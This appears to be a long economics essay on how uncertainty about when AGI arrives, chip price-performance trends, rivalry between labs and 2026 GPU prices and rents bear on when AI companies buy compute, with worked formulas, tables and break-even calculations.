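
Here σ measures how much the project's value varies each year, and ρ is the interest rate. If ρ is 2 percent and σ is 14 percent, b is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

McDonald and Siegel also considered a project that might suddenly become worthless, for instance because a competitor releases something better. They found that a yearly chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the arrival of AGI would end the opportunity, their formula can therefore account for it by adding λ, the yearly chance of AGI, to the interest rate ρ. The table gives the resulting multiples at an interest rate of 2 percent.

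| Expected arrival of AGI | Value varies by 14% a year | Value varies by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| In 10 years | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| In 3 years | 1.18 | 1.8 |

A buyer with a short timeline should accept a lower expected return, because it has less time to benefit from good news. For a fairly predictable project, the required return differs little between a three-year and a ten-year timeline, and a data center expected to return 1.5 times its cost would be worth building now under either. A very unpredictable project expected to return twice its cost would be worth starting now under the three-year timeline but not the ten-year one. The timing of a purchase is therefore better evidence of a company's timeline when the payoff is highly uncertain. The calculation applies only to chips bought for use before AGI arrives. If a company wants to run AGI on its chips, AGI's arrival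 makes them more valuable.

### Learning from a pilot, and learning only by spending

A firm can also pay to learn more before it commits, by running a pilot. Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. The firm earns more when the best available AI is better and when it is more skilled at using AI. Deploying now brings in money immediately. Waiting costs nothing but teaches the firm nothing. A pilot earns nothing, but it makes the firm more skilled and leaves it free to deploy or give up once it sees how far AI has advanced.

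More uncertainty about AI progress, with the average unchanged, makes waiting and piloting more valuable because the firm can still decide not to deploy if progress disappoints. It does not change the value of deploying now. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm will learn from it is worth more than the pilot costs. If the firm will learn enough, a pilot is also better than deploying now. However, the skills a firm gains by running a full system make deploying now more attractive.

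In Tewari's numerical example, deployment costs 2 units and the firm expects AI next period to be 1.8 times as good as today's. If the installed system would benefit from a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is the best choice, with a value of 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and a loss of 0.098 for deploying now. If it would benefit from four fifths, deploying now is best, with a value of 0.358. Tewari chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate real returns.

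For an AI company, the closest equivalent of a pilot is to secure land and power, rent a modest number of chips, and leave the large chip order for later. A building with a grid connection can house several generations of hardware, so unlike a chip, it benefits from later progress. Early spending on sites is therefore weaker evidence that a company expects AGI soon than early spending on chips is. Tewari leaves out competition between firms, except for an optional fixed cost for delay.

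Tewari's firm can watch AI improve without paying for it, but the planner in *GATE*, the economic model of AI automation, learns nothing about AI by waiting. The version with uncertainty starts from several possible relationships between computing power and the share of work that AI can automate. They are identical at first, but all except one level off before AI can do all of it. The planner can find out which is true only by training ever larger models.

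*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) models a planner who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Initial AI investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, a drop of over a third. The same run included an adjustment that makes research look less rewarding, but that adjustment had barely changed initial investment on its own, so the drop came mainly from the doubt about full automation.

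Both figures are far above what the world actually invests. The 24 percent corresponds to about $25 trillion for 2025, and Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the gap. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. A company that doubts whether AGI is possible may still spend heavily early on if spending is the only way to find out.

### Spending gradually when the AGI date is uncertain

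The models of chip purchases treat the decision as one large order, but a buyer who is unsure when AGI will arrive can spread its spending over many years. The closest model that covers a full range of AGI dates is about charitable spending, not chips. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a fund that wants to make AGI safe. Each year the fund divides its capital between research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return. As preparation increases, the chance of a good outcome rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the fund should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

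| Median AGI date | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Shorter timelines mean faster spending in every column, especially when safety is hard. In that case, a fund with a median AGI date of 2030 should spend at least five times as fast as one with a median of 2050. When safety is easy, the ratio is less than two. If the timeline is long and safety is hard, the fund does best to save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve.

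The same ambiguity arises for chips, because a company's rate of spending depends on both when it expects AGI and how much computing it thinks AGI will require. If two companies expect AGI in the same year, one that thinks AGI needs a hundred times its present capacity may save up or build slowly, while one that thinks it has nearly enough may spend everything.

These percentages do not carry over to buying compute. Cook and Corlouer's fund grows by 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent over a decade, while a dollar set aside for chips buys 49 percent more each year, which is a much stronger reason to wait. On the other hand, an AI company can earn revenue from its chips, while the fund earns nothing by spending. Even for charities, the right spending rate is unclear. In the essay with once-a-decade decisions, the donor never spends more than 5 percent a year, even when the median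 AGI date is only ten years away, partly because money left over after AGI still has value in that model.

Cook and Corlouer also let the fund receive a warning, or "fire alarm", shortly before AGI arrives. With their estimates, this raised spending even before the warning. A six-month warning would be of little use for buying chips, because a new data center has a longer lead time. A company that wants large capacity when AGI arrives has to commit before any such warning.

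### How a rival can erase the value of waiting

Pindyck notes that a firm may be unable to wait if it expects a competitor to enter a market that has room for only one firm. In the widget example, waiting is worth $386 and building now is worth $300, so the firm should build now if there is more than a 22 percent chance that a competitor takes the market during the year.

That calculation treats the competitor's actions as chance events, but in practice the competitor is making the same calculation. In an example with invented numbers, two AI companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion. The chips cost $40 billion today or $20 billion in about 21 months. If both companies buy at the same time, each has an even chance of winning. If only one buys now, it has an 80 percent chance. The table shows one company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

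| | Rival waits | Rival buys now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 30 | 0 |
| Company buys now | 40 | 10 |

Each company does better by buying now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy now and make $10 billion each, although each would have made $30 billion if both had waited. Neither company's decision depends on when it expects AGI.

Buying early pays in this example if

(chance of winning with a head start − ½) × prize > saving from waiting

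The head start adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is worth $30 billion, more than the $20 billion saved by waiting. If the head start raised the chance to only 65 percent, it would be worth $15 billion, and both companies would wait.

Competition brings the date of investment forward until going first is no better than going second, which economists call pre-emption. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, traces the idea through several decades of research, including a 1985 paper by Fudenberg and Tirole. However, Weeds (2002) showed that rivals may both delay investing if a technology is risky enough.

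Tan's own model is about when to deploy AGI. A company deploys when leading is worth more than following, which happens once the value of AGI exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the cost of deploying, S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, and π is the chance that the AGI is safe. If deployment costs 10 and the AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe, a company deploys at a value of 11 when the follower gets nothing, but only at 56 when the follower gets 40 percent. The cost of a catastrophe does not appear, because leader and follower would suffer it equally. Tan concludes that even an enormous danger would not slow the race.

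That conclusion is too strong, because Tan compares only leading with following and leaves out the possibility that both companies wait and deploy a safer system later. The model also does not calculate what the option to wait is worth. The formula is more useful for its implication that nobody needs to hurry when the follower still gets a good share, and the same is true of buying chips.

Whether rivals can wait together also depends on how quickly each sees what the other does. In the table, a company that buys first makes $40 billion because its rival is slow to respond. If the rival saw the order at once and matched it before the first company gained a lead, the first company would make only $10 billion, and both would do better to wait.

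Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, prove a related result for two firms developing a dangerous technology. Beyond a certain level of risk, each firm would stop if the other did. If they see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by that point, because each knows the other will follow. If they learn of those decisions after a long enough delay, it can be rational for both to race until disaster strikes. The same is true if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. AI companies are closer to the case with long delays, because chip orders are hard to see from outside.

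Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, gives a different reason for heavy investment. The paper is mainly about education, where each extra point of skill raises pay by more than the last, and it extends the idea to companies that train AI. With returns like that, a company often has no reason to stop investing before it reaches its borrowing limit. When part of the reward comes from beating others, investment is also wasteful for the group. If half of the reward depends on being ahead, the last dollar invested is worth twice as much to the investor as to the group. The model has no AGI date, and its companies do not choose when to invest. But if a company spends up to its borrowing limit every year, outsiders cannot tell from its spending whether it expects AGI in three years or ten.

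### When rivalry makes long-timeline firms buy early

A company that expects AGI in ten years has a lot to gain by waiting, so buying now makes sense only if a head start is very valuable. If the only reward is AGI itself, a head start in chips is worth very little. At the recent pace of improvement, a dollar will buy about 55 times as much computing speed in ten years as it does now, and a rival that waited could outperform today's largest cluster for a small fraction of what that cluster cost.

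Rivalry makes such a company buy early if there is a prize to win before AGI arrives, or if an early lead outlasts the chips. Customers are one such early prize. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the capital expenditure of the large cloud companies as partly defensive, because a company that does not invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. It adds that defensive spending can still destroy value, as it does in the table when both companies buy. A lead might outlast the chips if early revenue pays for later purchases, if research done on today's chips keeps a company ahead, or if sites with power are scarce and the first buyer keeps them. A company that waits for cheaper chips also gains nothing if its rivals have already reserved the supply.

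In a market with a valuable near-term prize, one company with a short AGI timeline can cause all its rivals to buy compute earlier, even if their timelines are longer. Suppose one of the two companies in the table expects AGI in three years and will buy now whatever the other does. The other expects AGI in ten years and would prefer that both waited, but it would now make $10 billion by buying and nothing by waiting, so it buys too.

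## Measured gains in computing power per dollar

How much a buyer gains by waiting depends on how fast chips improve. The examples so far have mostly used Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent a year. That figure is an average over many chips and three years, and buyers at particular moments faced quite different rates of improvement.

### How Epoch AI arrives at 49 percent

Epoch AI combines sales and prices for 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divides the total peak speed of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. A chip that accounts for half of a quarter's spending therefore has half the weight in that quarter's average.

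AI chips can work with numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits gets the same score. On this measure, a dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The trend over those twelve quarters is growth of 49 percent a year after adjusting for inflation, or 45 percent without the adjustment. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) dashboard still gave 49 percent in November 2026, but its data stop at the end of 2025 and so exclude the price rises of 2026.

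The speeds are the peak figures on each chip's specification sheet. Real programs run slower, often because the chip is waiting for data from memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's data center chips from 2007 to 2025. It found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between chip and memory) per dollar grew by only 5 to 8 percent. A buyer whose programs spent all their time moving data would have no reason to wait, even on a ten-year timeline. Generating text for a few users at a time is close to this case.

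Epoch AI also uses a single price for most chips, so it misses discounts and later increases. The exceptions are Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, falling to $26,000 in 2025. For chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI counts what the companies pay manufacturers, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e scores 2.5 times as high as Nvidia's best chip. A company that rents TPUs also pays Google's margin. The effect on the trend is small because most of the money went to Nvidia. Leaving out the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the average for late 2025 by about 6 percent.

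Leaving out the server, network and building would exaggerate the gains if their cost per unit of computing fell more slowly than the chip's. This is probably not a problem for buildings and power, because their cost depends mainly on how much electricity the chips draw, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar. Servers are a bigger concern, because their prices rose sharply in 2026.

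### Why earlier estimates were lower

Epoch AI previously estimated that price-performance grew 37 percent a year. That estimate used the launch price of each leading GPU, including an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server, and counted each GPU model once, regardless of how many Nvidia sold. The new estimate instead weights chips by spending. It also starts only in 2023, so one generation of chips, Nvidia's Blackwell, has a large influence on it.

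The lower figure is consistent with longer-term data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of each year's fastest Nvidia GPU has risen 69 percent a year since 2007, while its price has risen 23 percent a year. That works out to about 37 percent more speed per dollar each year. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the speed per dollar of GPUs used for machine learning doubled every 2.1 years, or rose 39 percent a year.

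The two Epoch AI estimates are compatible, since 37 percent is just inside the new estimate's confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. A buyer planning ten years ahead should probably rely more on the longer record. For a buyer planning three years ahead, the date of the next launch matters more than either average.

### An 18-month wait in 2023 and in 2024

From spring 2023 to the end of 2024, more than half of all spending on AI chips went to the H100 and H200. Average computing power per dollar grew by only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024. After Blackwell went on sale, its share of spending rose from a fifth in the last quarter of 2024 to four fifths a year later, and average computing power per dollar roughly doubled each year.

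Based on Epoch AI's quarterly figures, a buyer who waited from the first quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024 got about 13 percent more performance per dollar. One who waited from the second quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 got about 2.4 times as much. Steady growth of 49 percent a year would have given both of them 1.8 times as much.

The table compares each buyer's total computation with what they would have had by buying immediately, assuming the chips ran until the buyer's deadline.

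| Start of an 18-month wait | Performance per dollar | AGI 3 years from the start | AGI 10 years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1.13 times | 44% less computation | 4% less |
| Mid-2024 | 2.4 times | 19% more | 103% more |

A buyer who began waiting for cheaper hardware in early 2023 benefited only if their deadline was more than 13 years away, while for one who began waiting in mid-2024, a deadline 2.6 years away was far enough. So a company that bought H100s in early 2023 did not necessarily expect AGI soon, and one that waited in mid-2024 could still have expected it within three years.

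A buyer with a ten-year horizon in early 2023 could still gain by waiting, but only by waiting until Nvidia's Blackwell chips were widely available. Waiting until the end of 2025 would have given the buyer 84 percent more computation than buying immediately.

The average also overstates how much a buyer with early access to Blackwell chips would have gained by waiting. Average price-performance rose by about 80 percent between late 2024 and late 2025, largely because more of the spending moved to Blackwell. A buyer who could already get a GB200, the first of the main Blackwell products, in late 2024 would have gained only about 35 percent by waiting a year for its successor, the GB300. Over the whole period, from the H100 in early 2023 to the GB300 in late 2025, the price-performance of Nvidia's newest chips improved by about 48 percent a year, roughly the same rate as the average.

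### Prices and deliveries in 2026

In 2026 a sharp rise in memory prices made AI servers more expensive. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that first-quarter contract prices were about four times their year-earlier level for one common kind of memory and about five times for another. Server makers then raised their prices by considerably more than their costs had risen. As a result, some operators slowed or abandoned projects.

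Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, arrived during this period. Nvidia sells it mainly as a rack of 72 GPUs, as it does the GB200 and GB300. The rack prices in the table below come from a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. The hourly figures come from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) and cover what an owner pays for hardware, electricity and data center space.

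| Rack | Quoted price | Owner's cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $2.8–3.4 million | $1.84 |
| GB300 | $6–6.5 million | $2.36 |
| Vera Rubin | $5–7 million | $3.57 |

These prices are rough. According to the same source, many quotes cover only the manufacturer's price without a proper warranty, and the Rubin quotes include about $1 million of storage. Morgan Stanley put a Rubin rack higher, at $7.8 million. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reported that $2 million of that was memory, 435 percent more than in a GB300 rack. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts memory at 26 percent of the cost for Rubin and 9 percent for the Blackwell racks. If the 9 percent refers to the GB300, those figures imply that a GB300 rack costs only about $4 million, which fits the hourly costs better than the $6 million quote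 does.

The comparison between Rubin and the GB200 is firmer, because Rubin costs a little under twice as much by both quoted price and hourly cost. According to SemiAnalysis, Rubin's peak speed is about 3.5 times that of the GB200 in 4-bit and 8-bit calculations but about 1.6 times in 16-bit. Rubin therefore provides about 1.8 times as much 4-bit and 8-bit speed per dollar as the GB200, but about 18 percent less 16-bit speed. At Morgan Stanley's price, the 4-bit and 8-bit gain falls to about 1.4 times.

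Early tests show gains of a similar size. The cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, on a pre-production Rubin rack. Ibarra and colleagues compared its results with the GB200's performance in July 2026. Rubin produced about 1.5 times as much text per dollar as the GB200 when each user received up to 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, and three times as much at 200. Ibarra and colleagues expect the lead to grow as engineers tune their software for the new chip.

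A buyer that waited from early 2025 to late 2026 got more computing power per dollar, provided it bought Rubin and could use low-precision arithmetic, but it gave up about 21 months of computing. With a gain of 1.8 times, a buyer that in early 2025 expected AGI in three years would get 25 percent less computation before then by waiting than by buying GB200s immediately. A buyer that expected AGI in ten years would get almost 50 percent more by waiting. The two choices give equal computation for a timeline of about four years.

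A buyer who waited only from late 2025 gained less. At ordinary speeds, Rubin's cost advantage over the GB300 is somewhat less than twofold. The gain also depends on what limits the buyer's work. Rubin has 2.8 times the GB300's memory bandwidth for about 1.5 times the hourly cost, a far bigger improvement than the long-run trend in bandwidth per dollar would suggest. Its memory capacity is the same, so each dollar buys about a third less capacity.

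Buyers who waited and then bought the same Blackwell hardware paid more for it. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* that strong demand was raising the prices of existing GPUs, on top of what server makers were adding.

Some buyers who waited for Rubin still could not get one by late 2026. Nvidia had said that production shipments would begin in the fall, and in mid-November it announced that the racks had shipped. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, names five cloud providers receiving them, including CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue of $107.6 billion,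 so most buyers were still receiving older chips.

Prices may rise again in 2027. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to October, and it expects 71% to 72% in the next one, which suggests that it is absorbing some of its higher costs. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the financial year that starts in early 2027. If it passes on more of those costs, a buyer who waits another few months will pay more for the same chip. None of the formulas for the best purchase date account for this, because in all of them price-performance only goes up.

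### Better algorithms also run on old chips

The cost of getting a given result from AI falls much faster than the cost of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) collected the prices of running language models on standard science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best results for the money, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten each year.

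Some of that decline came from competition, which cut the profit margins of companies selling access to their own models. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any provider can download and run. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science and mathematics tests. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, assuming that the cost of a given performance fell 30 percent a year, which means 43 percent more performance per dollar. This left a gain of slightly more than threefold a year from better algorithms.

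Replacing 43 percent with Epoch AI's newer 49 percent makes little difference. But the average new chip improved about twofold a year during most of the period studied, and if providers ran these models mainly on new chips, the algorithmic factor falls to about 2.3. The statistical uncertainty is even larger, with 90 percent intervals of about 1.5 to 7 for science and 1.4 to 8 for mathematics. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only the best value ones, the factor dropped to 1.9 for mathematics, and they found no algorithmic progress for science. Threefold a year is a reasonable central guess for the best models, but much less certain than the hardware trend. It also applies only to the cost of running models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate.

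Better algorithms give a buyer less reason to wait than better chips do, even if algorithms improve twice as fast, because new algorithms can usually run on chips the buyer already owns.

Suppose a buyer has two years until its deadline and is considering waiting a year to buy chips. If chips become three times as fast after a year and algorithms stay the same, buying now yields two units of work and waiting yields three. If algorithms become three times as efficient and chips stay the same, buying now yields four units, one in the first year and three in the second, while waiting yields three. Unless chips improve or get cheaper, algorithmic progress doesn't make waiting worthwhile, because the early buyer gets the same second-year work as the late buyer, plus the first year's work.

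When chips are also improving, better algorithms strengthen the case for waiting, as in the fixed-deadline model. If chips in the example improve by 49 percent and algorithms improve threefold, waiting yields about 4.5 units and buying now yields four. With the chip improvement alone, waiting would yield 1.5 units and buying now would yield two.

Better software can lower the cost of running a chip after it has been bought. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with the GB200's performance in 2025 and in July 2026. At 200 tokens a second, running the model on the GB200 cost five times as much as on Rubin in the 2025 results, but only three times as much in the July 2026 results. Software improvements had therefore cut the cost of running the model on the GB200 by about 40 percent.

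Some improvements need new hardware. Rubin chips can store a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in about three bits each and decompress them as they calculate. This reduces the number of Rubin chips needed to hold the weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, from six to four. Owners of older chips can't get this saving from a software update, so it counts as a hardware gain when deciding whether to buy.

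## Rental prices and the cost of having waited

Rental prices show what a buyer gives up by waiting for better chips, because a company without chips has to rent them and a company with spare chips can rent them out. Rents for older chips rose in 2026, which made waiting expensive. Most of the industry had expected those rents to fall quickly once Blackwell spread.

### What a rental price measures

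The rent for an accelerator covers the chip, a share of the server, network, building and electricity, and the provider's profit. The price depends heavily on how long the customer commits.

On-demand and spot customers pay by the hour. On-demand customers keep the chips for as long as they like, while spot customers usually pay a fluctuating price for spare capacity that the provider can take back. According to SemiAnalysis, startups and smaller AI labs mostly sign contracts of one to three years. The largest labs sign for four or five years, often for 50 megawatts at a time, enough for about 24,000 GB300 GPUs. Most of the money in the market is spent under contracts, at privately negotiated prices.

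The table gives two measures of the hourly price of an H100, both from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column shows the middle half of prices in a market survey. The composite index combines survey results with prices collected from cloud companies, and gives the largest companies more weight than small ones.

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
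|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the middle of the contract range rose 38 percent, from $1.70 to $2.35, while the composite fell four cents. The composite alone therefore did not show the severe shortage. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so the first sign of extra demand is chips selling out, as on-demand H100s did in February.

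Advertised prices also differ from the prices customers pay. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two samples cover different rentals over different dates, so the gap doesn't measure the typical discount.

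Public benchmarks for these prices are very new. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* reported in August that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on a month's rent of an H100 or a Blackwell B200. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reported that the price agency Platts, best known for oil, began publishing daily GPU rents on December 1. Some publishers of price data have interests in the market. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals, and CME and several trading firms own shares in Silicon Data, whose indexes would settle the futures.

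### The rise in rents to October 2026

Contract rental prices for the H100 fell by about 44 percent between early 2023 and October 2025, or roughly 21 percent a year. Blackwell could do the same work much more cheaply, so most people in the industry expected the fall to continue or speed up.

Demand grew faster than supply. SemiAnalysis attributes the first part of the increase to companies running open-weight models in late 2025, and the next part to AI agents, which work through long, multi-step tasks and use far more computation than a chatbot answering a question. Some operators also postponed new servers because memory was expensive. One-year H100 rents passed $2 in late January. By March, SemiAnalysis could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent for any length of time, and some tenants were subletting parts of their clusters. Owners were renewing old H100 contracts at the same rates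 customers had agreed to two or three years earlier.

A company that needed 1,000 H100s for a year would have paid about $14.9 million if it signed in October 2025 and about $20.6 million if it signed in March 2026. Waiting those five months would have added about $5.7 million, if the company could find the chips at all.

Rents kept rising after that, though unevenly. An H100 price published by the data company Ornn reached a record $2.94 on May 25 and then fell by 3 to 9 percent, according to Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. In August Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said rents for the H100 and the older A100 had risen about 20 percent since January but had been flat for the previous 20 days. The index of completed H100 rentals rose another 4.6 percent in the month to mid-October. Rents for newer chips reached their autumn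 highs between mid-October and mid-November.

### Falling rents in late November

Ornn's indexes then fell. The table's figures come from SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, which reposts a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe. The peak prices are calculated from the reported percentage falls.

| Chip | Peak rent per hour | Rent in late November | Fall |
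|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and few customers would pay more than twice as much for that. So the H200 figures here and the $2.74 for an H100 in October are probably for different kinds of rental. Changes within one index are more reliable than comparisons between indexes.

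Other reports from the same weeks described weaker prices. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply". SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, which rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google, had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), the cut gave small customers the price that large ones already paid. Small customers had paid extra because chips were scarce, so the cut suggests that scarcity had eased for them.

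SemiAnalysis also told clients that Anthropic would probably not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was already offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below Ornn's price. Under its contract, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX has delivered everything. The price or quantity could change soon, because the agreement can be cancelled at 90 days' notice after early 2027. Anthropic executives told financial analysts that the agreement would not run beyond the middle of 2027. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said Anthropic would very probably rent more.

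Not all rents fell. In the week to November 28, B300 rents fell 5.7 percent but B200 rents rose 4.7 percent, and H100 and H200 rents also rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported Musk's claim that rentals of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but large training runs do need tightly connected chips, so the two prices could plausibly diverge.

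Some of the extra supply came from customers who had rented too much. Brokers told The Information in early December that AI developers were quietly reselling capacity. One broker described a reseller, without naming it, as a well-known startup with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, explains that these companies had signed long contracts to secure scarce chips and were paying for them even when no training run was using them. Rents on multi-year contracts were also falling. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that new curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers could also free capacity for American labs.

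These explanations involve more supply or badly matched contracts, and none requires total demand for AI to have fallen. A few weeks of prices is also too little data to establish a trend.

### How long a chip keeps earning

The value of buying early depends on how long the chip will earn money. Some cloud companies spread the cost of their GPUs over six years in their accounts. For a $26,000 chip, the charge is about $4,300 a year. If they spread the cost over three years instead, the charge would be about $8,700 a year, and reported profits in those years would be lower by the difference.

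Until late 2025, financial analysts criticised companies that depreciated their chips over six years. The analysts expected each new generation of chips to push down rents for the previous one so quickly that the older chips would stop being worth running.

The best evidence against them concerns the A100, because Nvidia announced it more than six years ago, in 2020. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) found that customers were renting 90 percent of the A100s listed by on-demand providers at the start of September, up from 74 percent in March. The spot price rose 20 percent over those six months, even though providers listed 13 percent more A100s.

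Ornn attributes the rise in A100 rents to open-weight models, which run well enough on old hardware when the rent is low. For one such model, gpt-oss-120b, it calculated that a fully used A100 produces a million tokens for $0.12, compared with $0.27 for an H100. The calculation combines tests run with different software, so the exact ratio is doubtful. Ornn also does not show that open-weight models caused the rise, since a general shortage would have raised A100 rents too.

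The critics could still be right about profits even if chips run for six years. Suppose rents fall by a third each year, in line with the improvement in new chips. A chip would then earn 77 percent of its six-year income in the first three years, but a company spreading the chip's cost evenly over six years would have charged only half of it by then, so profits would look too high at first and too low later.

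Even at that rate of decline, rent that starts at $2.35 an hour would cover an H100's electricity for about six years. SemiAnalysis's figure of 24,000 GB300s in 50 megawatts implies about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, or 21 cents an hour at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 needs less power than a GB300, so its electricity would cost less.

The events of November weaken the case for long useful lives a little, because they show how much of the 2026 evidence came from a shortage. High rents during a shortage don't show what happens to old chips when customers have a choice. But rents have fallen only slightly so far relative to their level. At $5 an hour, an H200 rented 80 percent of the time brings in about $35,000 a year, more than the chip's average price in 2025.

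In its own estimates of long-term rents, Ornn also assumes large falls for newer chips. The estimated rate for a five-year A100 rental is 80 percent of the one-month rate, compared with 60 percent for the H100, 54 percent for the B200 and 44 percent for the H200. Ornn's analysts produce these estimates, and nobody is obliged to trade at them. They are at least consistent with the view that six years was a reasonable life for the A100, but that an owner who paid 2026 prices for Blackwell should not count on 2026 rents for six years.

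### When a year's delay pays

A buyer choosing between buying now and buying the same computing capacity next year should wait only if

fall in price + interest saved > net income forgone

If an H100 costs $26,000 and price-performance grows by 49 percent a year, the same speed will cost 33 percent less next year, which saves about $8,550. Keeping the money for a year at 8 percent interest earns another $2,080, so waiting is worth about $10,600. Renting the chip out at $2.35 an hour for every hour of the year brings in about $20,600, so buying now is better.

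No owner rents out a chip for every hour, and running it costs money. Ornn's average occupancy for A100s between March and September was 80 percent. At that rate, and after paying 21 cents an hour for electricity, the H100's income falls to about $15,000. Buying now is still better, but by less.

By the same calculation, at the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour, the chip would have earned about $10,400 over the year, almost exactly what the buyer would have saved by waiting. A rent 65 cents an hour lower was therefore enough to remove the clear reason to buy.

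The rule leaves out physical wear. A buyer who waits a year has a chip that is a year newer, which matters if heavy use eventually breaks it. If chips wear out after six years, this adds about $2,900 to the value of waiting, but buying now is still better at $2.35. If they wear out after three, it adds about $5,800, and waiting becomes slightly better. These figures exclude obsolescence because the fall in price already accounts for it.

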